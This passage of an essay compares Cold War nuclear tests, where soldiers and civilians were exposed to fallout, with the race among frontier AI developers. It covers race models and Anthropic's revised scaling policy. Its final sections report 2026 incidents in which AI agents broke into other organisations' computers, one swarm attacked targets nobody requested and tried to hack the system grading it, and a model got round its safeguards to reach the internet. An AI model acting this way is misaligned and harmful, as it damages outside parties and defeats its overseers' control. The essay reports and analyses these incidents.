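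Secrecy also weakened the evidence for later claims. Zhukov praised Sorokin verbally, but nothing in Sorokin's service file showed that he had been at Totskoye. The army discharged him in 1958 without the medical examination its rules required. Ernest Kan, another veteran, developed constant headaches four years after the exercise and later lost a lung to cancer. In the late 1980s, staff at a military clinic refused to treat him. He complained that scientists had monitored the test animals for several years but simply sent the soldiers home.

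Red Star ended the silence about the exercise on 29 September 1989, with an article whose headline mentioned an explosion "we can tell about now". According to Remnick's Washington Post report, *Soviets Exposed Troops to Nuclear Bomb*, the newspaper described frightened young soldiers in foxholes and admitted that nobody had considered the long-term effects of the radiation. Soldiers and officers then began writing to the government to ask for treatment. But some officials still denied the facts in the early 1990s, when generals tried to persuade a group of survivors that the explosion had been an "imitation".

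*When Russia used an atomic bomb on people* (2022), an article on the British military website Wavell Room, says that more documents came out after the Soviet Union collapsed, but that many others no longer exist and no one is likely ever to know the full facts.

### Benefits and proof

In December 1991 the Russian parliament extended the benefits for Chernobyl victims to members of "units of special risk", a category that includes men who took part in nuclear tests or in exercises with nuclear weapons. The Committee of Special Risk Contingent Veterans had about 6,000 members in the early 1990s and also accepted men who had assembled warheads at the test sites.

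The law did little for veterans who could not prove they had taken part. The Defence Ministry said it had trouble confirming participation from its archives, and the Pentagon had also struggled to list its own participants. In Russia, however, the state was asking veterans for proof of an exercise it had deliberately hidden.

In August 1993 Sorokin sued the ministry for $52,000, more than a hundred years' pay at the average Russian wage. Sergei Ushakov, a spokesman for the military prosecutor, unexpectedly took his side. He said there might be tens of thousands of victims of the Soviet military's "illegal actions" and expected the court to rule for Sorokin. But paying the same amount to all 44,000 men or their families would have cost about $2.3 billion, which Ushakov said would break the defence budget.

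### Totskoye and Desert Rock compared

The Marines' manoeuvre at shot Badger in April 1953 is the closest American parallel.

| | Badger, Nevada, 1953 | Totskoye, 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 23 kilotons, on a 300-foot tower | About 40 kilotons, 350 metres up |
| Nearest ordinary troops | 3.7 km | 5 km |
| Dose limit for troops | 6 R in six months | 10 R for the exercise |
| Monitoring | Two film badges a platoon, monitors with each platoon | Survey parties; no published doses for individual soldiers |
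| Consent | Men under orders, apart from 12 officer volunteers | Men under orders; Sorokin says nobody volunteered |
| Disclosure | Press coverage of the tests at the time | Troops' part secret until 1989 |

The Soviet troops faced a larger bomb than the Marines did, but from farther away. The distance at which a blast has a given strength grows with the cube root of the yield, so 40 kilotons at 5 kilometres has about the same effect as 23 kilotons at 4.2. The Marines at 3.7 kilometres therefore faced a somewhat stronger blast. They also faced more danger from fallout, because their bomb was on a tower. The Soviet dose limit was looser, but the available readings suggest that most men stayed far below it, while some of the Marines exceeded theirs.

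The Soviet army also planned more protection for civilians than the AEC gave the people of St George, who had no warning until the fallout was arriving. This was partly because Totskoye was a single explosion in a settled area, and nobody could have moved whole towns for every shot in Nevada. But the Americans could more often have taken the precautions of choosing a date by the expected wind and exploding the bomb high above the ground.

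American soldiers fared better afterwards, although not by much at first. Many of them had also promised secrecy, and Congress did not release them until 1996. But the Pentagon began tracing participants in 1977 and paid for studies such as the Defense Nuclear Agency's *Analysis of Radiation Exposure for Maneuver Units* (1985), which reconstructed doses for the troops of Desert Rock V. An American veteran without a film badge could at least cite an official estimate for his unit. Sorokin had no such estimate, but he could sue his army for damages, which the Feres doctrine barred the Marines from doing.

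## What the cases share, and whether rivalry was the cause

The Marines' manoeuvre at shot Badger and the exercise at Totskoye took place seventeen months apart under opposite political systems, yet both militaries sent men towards a nuclear explosion without recording each man's dose. The table compares the five main cases. The last column gives the number of years until the state formally acknowledged what it had done. The American counts end in 1990, when Congress apologised, and the Soviet counts end in 1989, when a government commission reported on the villages and the army's newspaper described Totskoye.

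| Case | Who decided | Who bore the risk | What officials knew | Safety objection, and how they settled it | Years until admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolon, 1949 | Secret directorate under Beria | About 1,000 villagers | Probably that rain and wind would worsen the fallout | None on record | 40 |
| Shot Badger, 1953 | The Army, after the AEC let the DOD set its own limits | 2,167 Marines | Fallout had blocked the troops' route at shot Nancy | Shields Warren had opposed closer positions in 1952; the AEC's chairman, Gordon Dean, told the DOD that the commission did not object to them | 37 |
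| Shot Harry, 1953 | AEC test staff | 4,500 people in St George, and others downwind | Two earlier shots had dropped heavy fallout off the site | Commissioner Zuckert questioned the site three days afterwards; testing went on under stricter rules | 37 |
| Hydrogen bomb at the Polygon, 1953 | The weapons ministry and the military | Villagers of Sarzhal and Karaul | Surveys of the 1949 and 1951 fallout | Scientists warned late; officials moved most people and kept the date | 36 |
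| Totskoye, 1954 | Marshal Zhukov, with the leadership's approval | 40,000 to 45,000 soldiers | Late September winds would endanger three towns | Zhukov himself objected to those winds and got an earlier date | 35 |

American victims waited about as long as Soviet ones for an admission, although they had newspapers, courts and an elected Congress. They learned more in the meantime, because the press reported the fallout on St George within days. Both governments made their admissions as the Cold War was ending, which fits the idea that rivalry had held them back. But Congress first helped American veterans with their claims in 1984, when relations with Moscow were very bad, so rivalry cannot have been the only obstacle.

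### Deadlines, doctors and secrecy

Officials were in a hurry in most of these cases, but seldom to meet a deadline set by the rival. The AEC rushed its first Nevada shots in early 1951 to be in time for its own tests at Enewetak, and Eisenhower approved shot Climax to protect the schedule for the 1954 Pacific tests. The closest case to a deadline set by the rival was Malenkov's announcement, four days before the 1953 Soviet test, that the Americans had lost their monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. The arms race made the programmes urgent, and officials then treated the programmes' own deadlines as if the rival had imposed them.

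Civilian officials were sometimes less cautious than the military. In January 1951 the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the largest of the five shots planned for Nevada, apparently because they had promised Truman there would be no big tests on the continent. According to Fehner and Gosling, the AEC's chairman, Gordon Dean, had to ask his staff "What does that 5th shot do?", but he was willing to fight for it if they thought it essential. Truman approved the shot.

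The doctors who might have objected to a test worked for the organisations that wanted it. Shields Warren and John Bugher belonged to the AEC, and the Moscow team that examined people in Ust-Kamenogorsk worked for a ministry that helped run the tests. They could advise but not stop a test. When the AEC's limits conflicted with the Army's plans in 1952, the AEC passed responsibility for the troops to the Defense Department, which wanted them there.

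Officials usually justified secrecy by the need to keep information from the enemy, but that does not explain everything they withheld. In January 1951 Dean drafted a two-page press release about the new Nevada site, and the whole second page dealt with radiation safety. The Joint Chiefs wanted to remove every mention of radioactive danger. George Marshall, the secretary of defense, had a better reason for concern, which was that the release might reveal to the Soviet Union that the United States had small nuclear weapons. The final version left out the precautions that people in Nevada could have read about, but still disclosed to Moscow that the tests would speed up weapons development. The AEC did hand out warning leaflets, but these said that nobody would announce the time of any test.

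Immunity from lawsuits is the last feature the cases share. American soldiers and Soviet villagers had no real chance to sue, but for decades nobody could be sure that civilians in Utah would lose in court. Immunity therefore did more to delay the admissions than to cause the tests.

### What the dose limits reveal

In the inequality B > w × H, w is the weight a state gives to harm to its own people. The exposure limit was 3 R in thirteen weeks for the AEC's workers, 6 R in six months for the troops at Badger, and 10 R at one shot for the officer volunteers. These limits might suggest that the government gave less weight to a soldier's health than to a laboratory worker's.

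The limits cannot prove this. Suppose that a body raises its limit until the gain from allowing one more roentgen, g, only just covers the harm that this roentgen does, h, multiplied by w. At the limit,

g = w × h, so w = g / h.

A roentgen does about the same harm to a Marine as to a technician. A higher limit for Marines may therefore mean a lower w, or that the Army gained more from each roentgen than the laboratory did. The limit for ordinary troops hardly differed from the limit for workers, who could also receive 6 R in six months.

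The volunteers' limit was 7 R above a worker's quarterly limit. At the Advisory Committee's rate, those 7 R add a risk of fatal cancer of about one in 180 for each man, or less than a tenth of an expected death among the twelve officers at Badger. An army that expected to fight a nuclear war might reasonably have accepted that risk to get first-hand reports, and these men had chosen their own distance. The limits also came from two different bodies, the DOD and the AEC, so even a real difference in w would not show how either one changed under pressure.

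More can be learned from inexpensive precautions, such as a warning about milk in St George. A warning meant paying for a few broadcasts and some powdered milk, but officials also feared that public alarm would close the Nevada site. If they believed a warning had even a small chance of doing that, and that the site was vital in the race with Moscow, they could think silence worthwhile without feeling any contempt for the people of Utah. In this way, rivalry can lead officials to withhold a warning because honesty seems too risky.

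But the fear that warning people would stop the tests was exaggerated. People in St George stayed indoors on the AEC's advice in 1953, and the tests continued. Utah's health authorities took action over milk in 1962 without halting the weapons programme. And if a site could stay open only while its neighbours did not understand the danger, officials were deciding for them how much risk to accept. Many people in Utah were patriotic and might have agreed to the tests and bought tinned milk.

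### Other explanations

Limited scientific knowledge partly excuses what happened. Nobody in 1953 could have calculated the number of deaths from a given dose, and the danger from iodine was less familiar than that from gamma rays. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments thought that during the Korean War the benefits of training seemed great, while cancers years later "likely seemed distant and small". But ignorance does not explain why officials kept quiet about what they did suspect, or why Butrico bought milk in shops to avoid alarming the dairies.

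Better knowledge did not end the tests either. In October 1957 the AEC's own advisory committee on biology and medicine said publicly that "it must be assumed that some harm will result from fallout radiation". It expected a small increase in leukaemia deaths and genetic damage that might in time be "large in absolute terms". It asked the AEC only to hold tests to the minimum that science and defence required, not to stop them.

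Military habit explains more about Badger and Totskoye than about St George and Dolon. Commanders accept some deaths in training, and General Cooney was willing to accept 100 R. In July 1957 five Air Force officers volunteered to stand directly below a two-kiloton air burst to show that such weapons could defend a populated area safely. They were right about the radiation, since instruments on the ground recorded no increase, but the demonstration shows how officers regarded personal risk. Military culture did not make such risks inevitable, though, since the Navy's doctors had refused to spray ships with radioactive material in 1952.

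Money and convenience mattered at least as much as the Soviet threat in some decisions. Admiral Parsons already wanted a test site in the United States before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. In 1953 the radiation safety unit in Nevada did not have enough pocket dosimeters to work efficiently, according to a military memorandum, and the Soviet threat does not explain that shortage. For the 1958 Pacific series, called Hardtack, the AEC proposed using Taongi, an uninhabited atoll, partly to make fallout on the people of Rongelap less likely. The Department of Defense refused because of the extra cost and the likely public reaction to a new test site.

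Hardtack also shows that many tests had more to do with competition among Americans than with the Soviet Union. Planners wanted 31 shots, including one of 25 megatons. In August 1957 Eisenhower was appalled by the size of the programme, even after the AEC had reduced it to about 25 shots. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, replied that he had allowed only half the shots the laboratories and the military had requested. Strauss later complained to the deputy secretary of defense that there were still too many designs and too much competition between the armed services, so rivalry with the Soviet Union was not the reason for all the requests.

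The people at greatest risk also had little political influence. Southern Utah had few ranchers. Southern Paiute and Western Shoshone people lived near the Nevada site, and the Shoshone claimed the site under an 1863 treaty. Most villagers near the Polygon were Kazakhs, whose doctors had to argue with officials from Moscow. The National Security Council reserved the most dangerous American tests for places like Enewetak, whose people could not vote in American elections.

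Officials were more careful about some places than others. Test staff called off the drop of Climax when rain threatened Salt Lake City, and the Soviet organisers waited for a wind that would carry fallout away from their own closed town of Kurchatov. Both places had far more people than a village, so the same dose would have done more harm there, which weakens the evidence that officials held villagers in contempt. But population cannot justify leaving sixty people behind in Karaul or failing to telephone a few herders in Nevada. Rivalry cannot explain why some people got less protection than their neighbours, because it was the same for everyone in each country.

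### Britain, France and the uranium miners

Britain tested in Australia from 1952 to 1957 and in the central Pacific in 1957 and 1958. In October 1953, at Emu Field in South Australia, it fired the Totem 1 bomb in winds that an earlier British study had linked to unacceptable fallout. An Australian royal commission concluded in 1985 that those who decided to fire had failed to consider people living downwind at Wallatinna, where Aboriginal residents described a black mist that made them ill. Britain had reason to hurry because it was behind both the Soviet Union and the United States, but waiting for a different wind would have set it back very little. In 1957 it rushed its hydrogen bomb tests largely because it feared that an international ban would come first.

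France makes a better comparison, because it kept testing in the air after it had learned to test underground. It exploded four bombs above the Algerian desert in 1960 and 1961, then tested in tunnels. In May 1962 radioactive material burst out of the tunnel at the Béryl test and contaminated soldiers and two visiting ministers. After Algeria became independent, France moved its tests to Polynesia, where it exploded more than forty bombs in the atmosphere between 1966 and 1974. By 1966 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing in the atmosphere.

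French governments wanted a hydrogen bomb and said that the atolls were not ready for underground tests. But they were not in a close race with anyone and could have spent longer preparing. In July 1974 the cloud from one test drifted over Tahiti, the most populous island, and the authorities did not warn the inhabitants. France did not pass a law setting up a compensation scheme until 2010. Distance from Paris seems to have mattered more in this case than pressure to keep pace with the Soviet Union.

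American uranium miners suffered similar neglect, though their work had no test deadline. Doctors knew before the Second World War that men in the radioactive mines of Saxony and Bohemia died of lung cancer. In 1950 the US Public Health Service began studying miners on the Colorado Plateau, many of them Navajo. Its staff found dangerous levels of radon, a radioactive gas, and knew that better ventilation would reduce them. They did not warn the miners about cancer, because they depended on the mine owners for access. The AEC bought the uranium but said it had no authority over safety in privately run mines.

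The arms race did affect the miners, since the government was desperate for uranium around 1950. But by the late 1950s it had contracted for more than it needed and was cutting purchases, and it still set no enforceable federal limit on radon until 1967. If rivalry had been the main reason for neglecting the miners, they should have received protection when the shortage ended.

Judging by these comparisons, rivalry was an important cause of the harm but not a sufficient one, and some of the harm did not require it. Rivalry explains much more about why the states tested so early and so often than about who went unprotected. The clearest evidence that it also lowered w is Soviet. In 1960 men told Kazakh doctors that reporting illness meant "helping imperialism", and the army's newspaper later admitted that nobody had thought to question anything that strengthened the army. The AEC's papers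 contain nothing quite so direct, and officials there usually worried about schedules and public opinion.

### Rivals who took precautions and stopped

The United States and the Soviet Union became more careful in several ways as their arms race got worse, so rivalry did not always make governments careless. The United States tested its largest bombs in the Pacific, though this moved much of the danger onto other people. The Soviet Union began to explode large bombs high in the air, and by 1957 both states had stricter rules than in 1953.

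The most striking example is underground testing, a protection against fallout that the United States developed while its rivalry with the Soviet Union was intensifying. By 1956 worldwide concern about fallout had persuaded American weapons scientists to look for another way to test. Edward Teller and David Griggs of the Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that a deep hole would cost about as much as a test tower. In July 1957 Los Alamos fired a small bomb at the bottom of an open shaft 500 feet deep. The explosion blew off the shaft's lid and sent blue fire hundreds of feet into the air, but produced only a tenth of the usual fallout. On 19 September Livermore fired a 1.7-kiloton bomb called Rainier in a tunnel shaped like a buttonhook, so that the shock would close the passage before debris could escape. No radioactivity came out. Two weeks later the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the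 first satellite.

Before Rainier, Strauss insisted that seismologists from outside the government check whether the shot might cause an earthquake. The AEC feared being blamed for one. It had not shown the same concern about fallout in milk in 1953. Although the race was the same, the agency took more care over an earthquake, which everyone would have noticed at once, than over cancers that nobody could trace to the tests. Growing public attention between 1953 and 1957 may also explain some of the difference.

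The pause in testing from late 1958 to 1961 shows that rivals could also stop testing. Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence had told Congress in June 1957 that a ban would be "a crime against the people", because it would prevent work on bombs with less fallout. Eisenhower was shaken, but after Sputnik he also began to hear from scientists who did not build weapons. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported in March 1958 that monitors could detect all but very small underground explosions. In April the president's science advisers concluded that a ban would "freeze the edge" the United States held, so rivalry gave Washington, which believed it was ahead, a reason to stop.

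The pause did little to cut fallout at first. Both states hurried to finish their tests before it began, and the United States fired 37 shots in Nevada in the last seven weeks. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and there were 178 explosions worldwide in 1962, the most in any year. The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy defended it partly on health grounds, telling Americans that the number of children harmed by fallout might seem statistically small but still mattered.

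The arms race continued after the treaty. The United States eventually conducted a total of 1,030 tests, most of them underground. Testing underground let each state keep improving its weapons with much less danger to its own people, so the treaty is better evidence about precautions than about trust. Each state had known how to test this way for some years before it agreed to the treaty, but neither was willing to give up atmospheric tests for good until the other did.

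### The case for deterrence

Defenders of the tests argue that the losses were small beside the war that the weapons prevented. Fehner and Gosling, writing for the US Department of Energy, say that the Nevada tests produced better and safer weapons and "helped deter an all-out hot war". A simple calculation shows how strong this argument is. Take 10,000 American deaths from fallout as a rough estimate and 50 million deaths in a nuclear war, the number that Lawrence thought cleaner weapons might save. The tests were worth their cost in lives if they reduced the chance of such a war by more than

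10,000 / 50,000,000 = 1 in 5,000.

Many reasonable people would accept that a planner in 1951, with a war in Korea and memories of Pearl Harbor, could have given full weight to every citizen's welfare and still chosen to test atomic weapons.

But if the tests instead raised the chance of war by 1 in 5,000, by frightening the other side or pushing it to arm faster, they caused another 10,000 expected deaths. Each state's tests also gave the other a reason to test, so both could suffer the fallout and end up in about the same military position. Nobody can measure such small changes in the risk of war, and the Bethe panel could not even say whether a ban would help or hurt the United States militarily.

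The deterrence argument also applies to the programme as a whole, but many of the worst decisions concerned details. Deterrence would have been just as strong if children in St George had drunk powdered milk, or if the Soviet organisers had waited for the rain to stop at Dolon. The argument also doesn't answer Judge McKay's objection in the Utah case that everyone shared the protection but only some people got cancer. Deterrence explains why officials accepted some harm, but it does not justify hiding it, because a state that believes in the bargain can still warn the people who bear the harm and pay them.

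### Testing "on an equal basis"

The same arguments returned in October 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of War, the new name for the DOD, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He said others seemed to be testing, so the United States should too, according to the Arabic service of Euronews. Lewis and Stein (2025), in the arms control podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the order went to the wrong department, since the Department of Energy tests warheads. It was not clear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests.

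Officials have since narrowed the meaning. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, as ruling out a return to huge atmospheric explosions. He said the standard would be what China and Russia were doing, and that the United States would not stay at an "intolerable disadvantage". In March his superior, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the government had made no decision and would not rule out underground explosions, but that it had not discussed atmospheric ones (The Straits Times, *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*).

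The alleged disadvantage is hard to verify. The main charge is that China secretly exploded a small bomb on 22 June 2020 in a large underground cavity, which would have muffled the shock. China calls this a lie. A Washington research institute found no conclusive evidence in satellite pictures, and the organisation that monitors the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty detected no nuclear test. But its network reliably detects only explosions above about 500 tons, and American officials put this one at 10 tons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The network could therefore have missed an explosion that small. DiNanno spoke of Chinese tests in the "hundreds of tons", which may refer to other explosions or to the true size of a muffled one.

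Even if the charge is true, the United States might lose by responding in kind. It has carried out about half of the 2,056 nuclear tests in history and certifies its weapons every year with computer models and other experiments. Specialists told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. The gain B in the inequality could therefore be negative. Other specialists disagree and want explosive tests to check ageing warheads. The decision is not very urgent either way, since the Congressional Research Service estimated that preparing a test would take two to three years.

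Russia has promised "proportionate" countermeasures if anyone tests, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*. Robert Floyd, head of the test-ban organisation, warned of a "domino effect" in the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026. Underground tests would not put fallout over towns as the Harry test did, unless one leaked badly, as America's Baneberry test did in 1970. The danger to people living nearby would probably be much smaller than in the 1950s, and the main harm would be a new round of testing by several states.

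So far the United States has focused on detection and talks. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, set off a chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise muffled nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Atwood and Winkie (2026) report that the United States was also pressing China for mutual visits to nuclear sites. Yet on 8 October Yeaw argued at the United Nations that the treaty could not be verified, and the American mission there called the norm against testing "an illusion".

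On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* calls the wording modest and non-committal. Two days earlier, TASS's *Russian, Chinese, US leaders could agree on new nuclear arms limitation measures* noted that the Trump administration had still not said whether it would carry out explosive tests.

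Safety oversight in Nevada is in dispute again. The doctors who questioned the tests in the 1950s knew when the next one would take place. In the summer of 2026, however, the head of an independent safety board told Congress that officials had denied the board unredacted reports, operational databases and the schedules of highly hazardous work, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site* (Neugeboren, 2026).

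## What the test record suggests about AI developers in a race

The companies building the most advanced AI systems are racing one another, and some of their leaders say the technology could cause a catastrophe. They worry especially about misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers who fear a rival might accept risks to the public and to themselves that they would refuse without one. The nuclear states exposed their own soldiers and villagers to such risks, although rivalry was only part of the cause.

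### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the claim into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

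A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so the team does not mind who wins when e is 0 and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

A team without competitors would choose complete safety, because it would win anyway. Now take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Both choose the same s, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε, and each extra win is worth s. But the team would have won half the races anyway, and in those the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε. It stops cutting when

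ε × s = ε × 1/2, so s = 1/2.

The race therefore ends in disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, but it would be 0.50 if both agreed on complete safety. Such an agreement would be hard to keep, because a team that cut its safety to about 0.82 while its rival stayed completely safe would win two races in three and raise its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.54.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

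| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Enmity and extra competitors make the race more dangerous, as expected. More surprisingly, so does information about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to compensate. When everyone's capability is known, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows. With enmity set at 1, a lead of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance.

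These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure a real company's capability and safety on the same scale. The model is also based on the assumption that every precaution slows development. A warning about milk in St George would have taken the AEC almost no time, so a race of this kind cannot explain why the AEC failed to give one.

### Information and trust between rivals

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled a race between states to use a dangerous military technology. They found that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. They also found that information about a rival can reduce or increase the danger, because states compete less when they discover they are far apart but have more reason to cut corners when they discover they are close. The United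 States sped up its own programme after the first Soviet bomb.

A state that is behind may also hold back. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, a lagging state that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. It is less certain to wait when the two sides are highly hostile.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, is self-defeating. Its supporters assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If they are right, racing raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of damage to liberal democracy.

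Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, as in the two-team example, where cheating on a careful rival raised a team's payoff. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. Inspections can solve a problem of trust, but they cannot persuade a state that wants to race anyway. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and put survival first, which may not be true of a company with investors.

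*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop their AI. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as the leader gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. Slowing down becomes more attractive when safety research is fast, the danger is high and the firms care about later profits. But the firms may race even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology can.

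### Anthropic weakens its pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that promise in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives competition as the reason for easing safety restrictions. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases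 AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons besides rivalry. It said that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the highest security standards alone. Under the new policy, Anthropic still promised to follow stricter rules when it could be confident that other developers were doing the same. This offer makes sense in a trust dilemma, provided somebody can check what the others are doing.

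An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if others did not make similar ones. This fairly answers the charge of bad faith, but it also means the original pledge was weakest when others had not made similar commitments, which is when the public most needed it. The AEC's 50-kiloton limit for Nevada had the same weakness, since the AEC exceeded it when it wanted a larger shot. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July, though a revision can tighten a policy as well as loosen it.

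### AI agents that left the test site

An AI agent is a system that can carry out a series of actions on a computer by itself. In 2026 four companies acknowledged that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases:

| Developer | Whose systems the AI entered | How the public found out |
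|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, another AI company | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI said about a week later, on 21 July, that its AI was responsible |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced the intrusions on 30 July, without naming the organisations |
| Meta | Another company | The case became public on 5 August; Meta blamed a misconfigured cybersecurity test |
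| Google | Three companies, in May | Google disclosed the intrusions on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal |

The OpenAI case was the most alarming. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Dario Amodei competes with OpenAI as Anthropic's chief executive, but he wrote that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

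These tests resemble those in Nevada more closely than any model of a race does. A developer ran a dangerous test, the danger spread beyond the site, and outsiders who had not agreed to the test had to deal with it. Google's four-month delay is also hard to defend, because an organisation that knows how an intruder got in can change its passwords and look for other damage. In two of Google's cases, the AI had found passwords and other credentials in a public repository.

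Cutting a test off from the internet is usually easy, so a company that knowingly failed to do it would be giving little weight to outsiders. Meta, however, described its case as a mistake. A mistake suggests carelessness, which haste may make worse, but it does not prove that anyone weighed the harm to outsiders and dismissed it. Continuing similar tests without fixing the fault would be stronger evidence of such disregard, just as the fallout at Nancy made the Marines' advance at Badger harder to excuse.

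### The pauses of autumn 2026

The companies also slowed down. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in September after one of them got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 28 September the company halted the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its researchers raised safety concerns.

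OpenAI had already called for the race to slow down. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. But OpenAI soon returned to the race. *AI #196*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by 26 November.

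In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, democratic governments and companies would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and the United States would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did.

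On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. After training any model that advanced the frontier, the company would also wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable. Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published their own proposals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far superintelligence can surpass people. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI also wanted common standards so that companies that spend longer on safety do not lose out to faster competitors.

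OpenAI paused after an incident, but Amodei stressed that Anthropic had not had one. A delay without an accident is better evidence of caution, because the company was not just reacting to an embarrassing failure. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's argument that six weeks is a long time when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work, although smaller research projects continued during the delay.

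The most serious criticism is that nobody outside Anthropic can check its account of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original training date and will not see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, and released new models ten days before its stock began trading. Anthropic probably did move the date, as Tech Trenches accepts, because a false statement in a share prospectus can bring legal trouble, but the delay held back a future product and not the ones on sale.

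A pause can also reduce one danger while increasing another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes the danger of having a model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn before each new model, but it also means more months with the existing ones. If existing models carried a 1% chance of catastrophe each month, a six-week pause would add about 1.5 percentage points of risk, and it would be worthwhile only if the safety work done in those weeks reduced later danger by more than that. Waiting for a better wind at Dolon involved no such trade-off, because a bomb produces no fallout until it explodes.

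### Where the comparison holds

Like the AEC, AI developers judge the safety of what they build. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But Anthropic itself would make that judgement, and it would lose a great deal of money by stopping. Anthropic's researchers may be honest, but so were the AEC's doctors, and their superiors could still overrule them.

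Rivals also put pressure on the timetable. This pressure is more direct for AI companies than it was for the nuclear programmes, because a competitor may release a better product within weeks. Companies also have their own deadlines, as Anthropic did before its stock market listing on 19 November.

Bystanders have had little say in either atomic testing or AI development. Neither the ranchers whose sheep were exposed to fallout nor Hugging Face, which was affected by OpenAI's test, had volunteered. Customers choose to use an AI system and can stop, but people who never use one could still be harmed by an attack on a hospital or a power grid.

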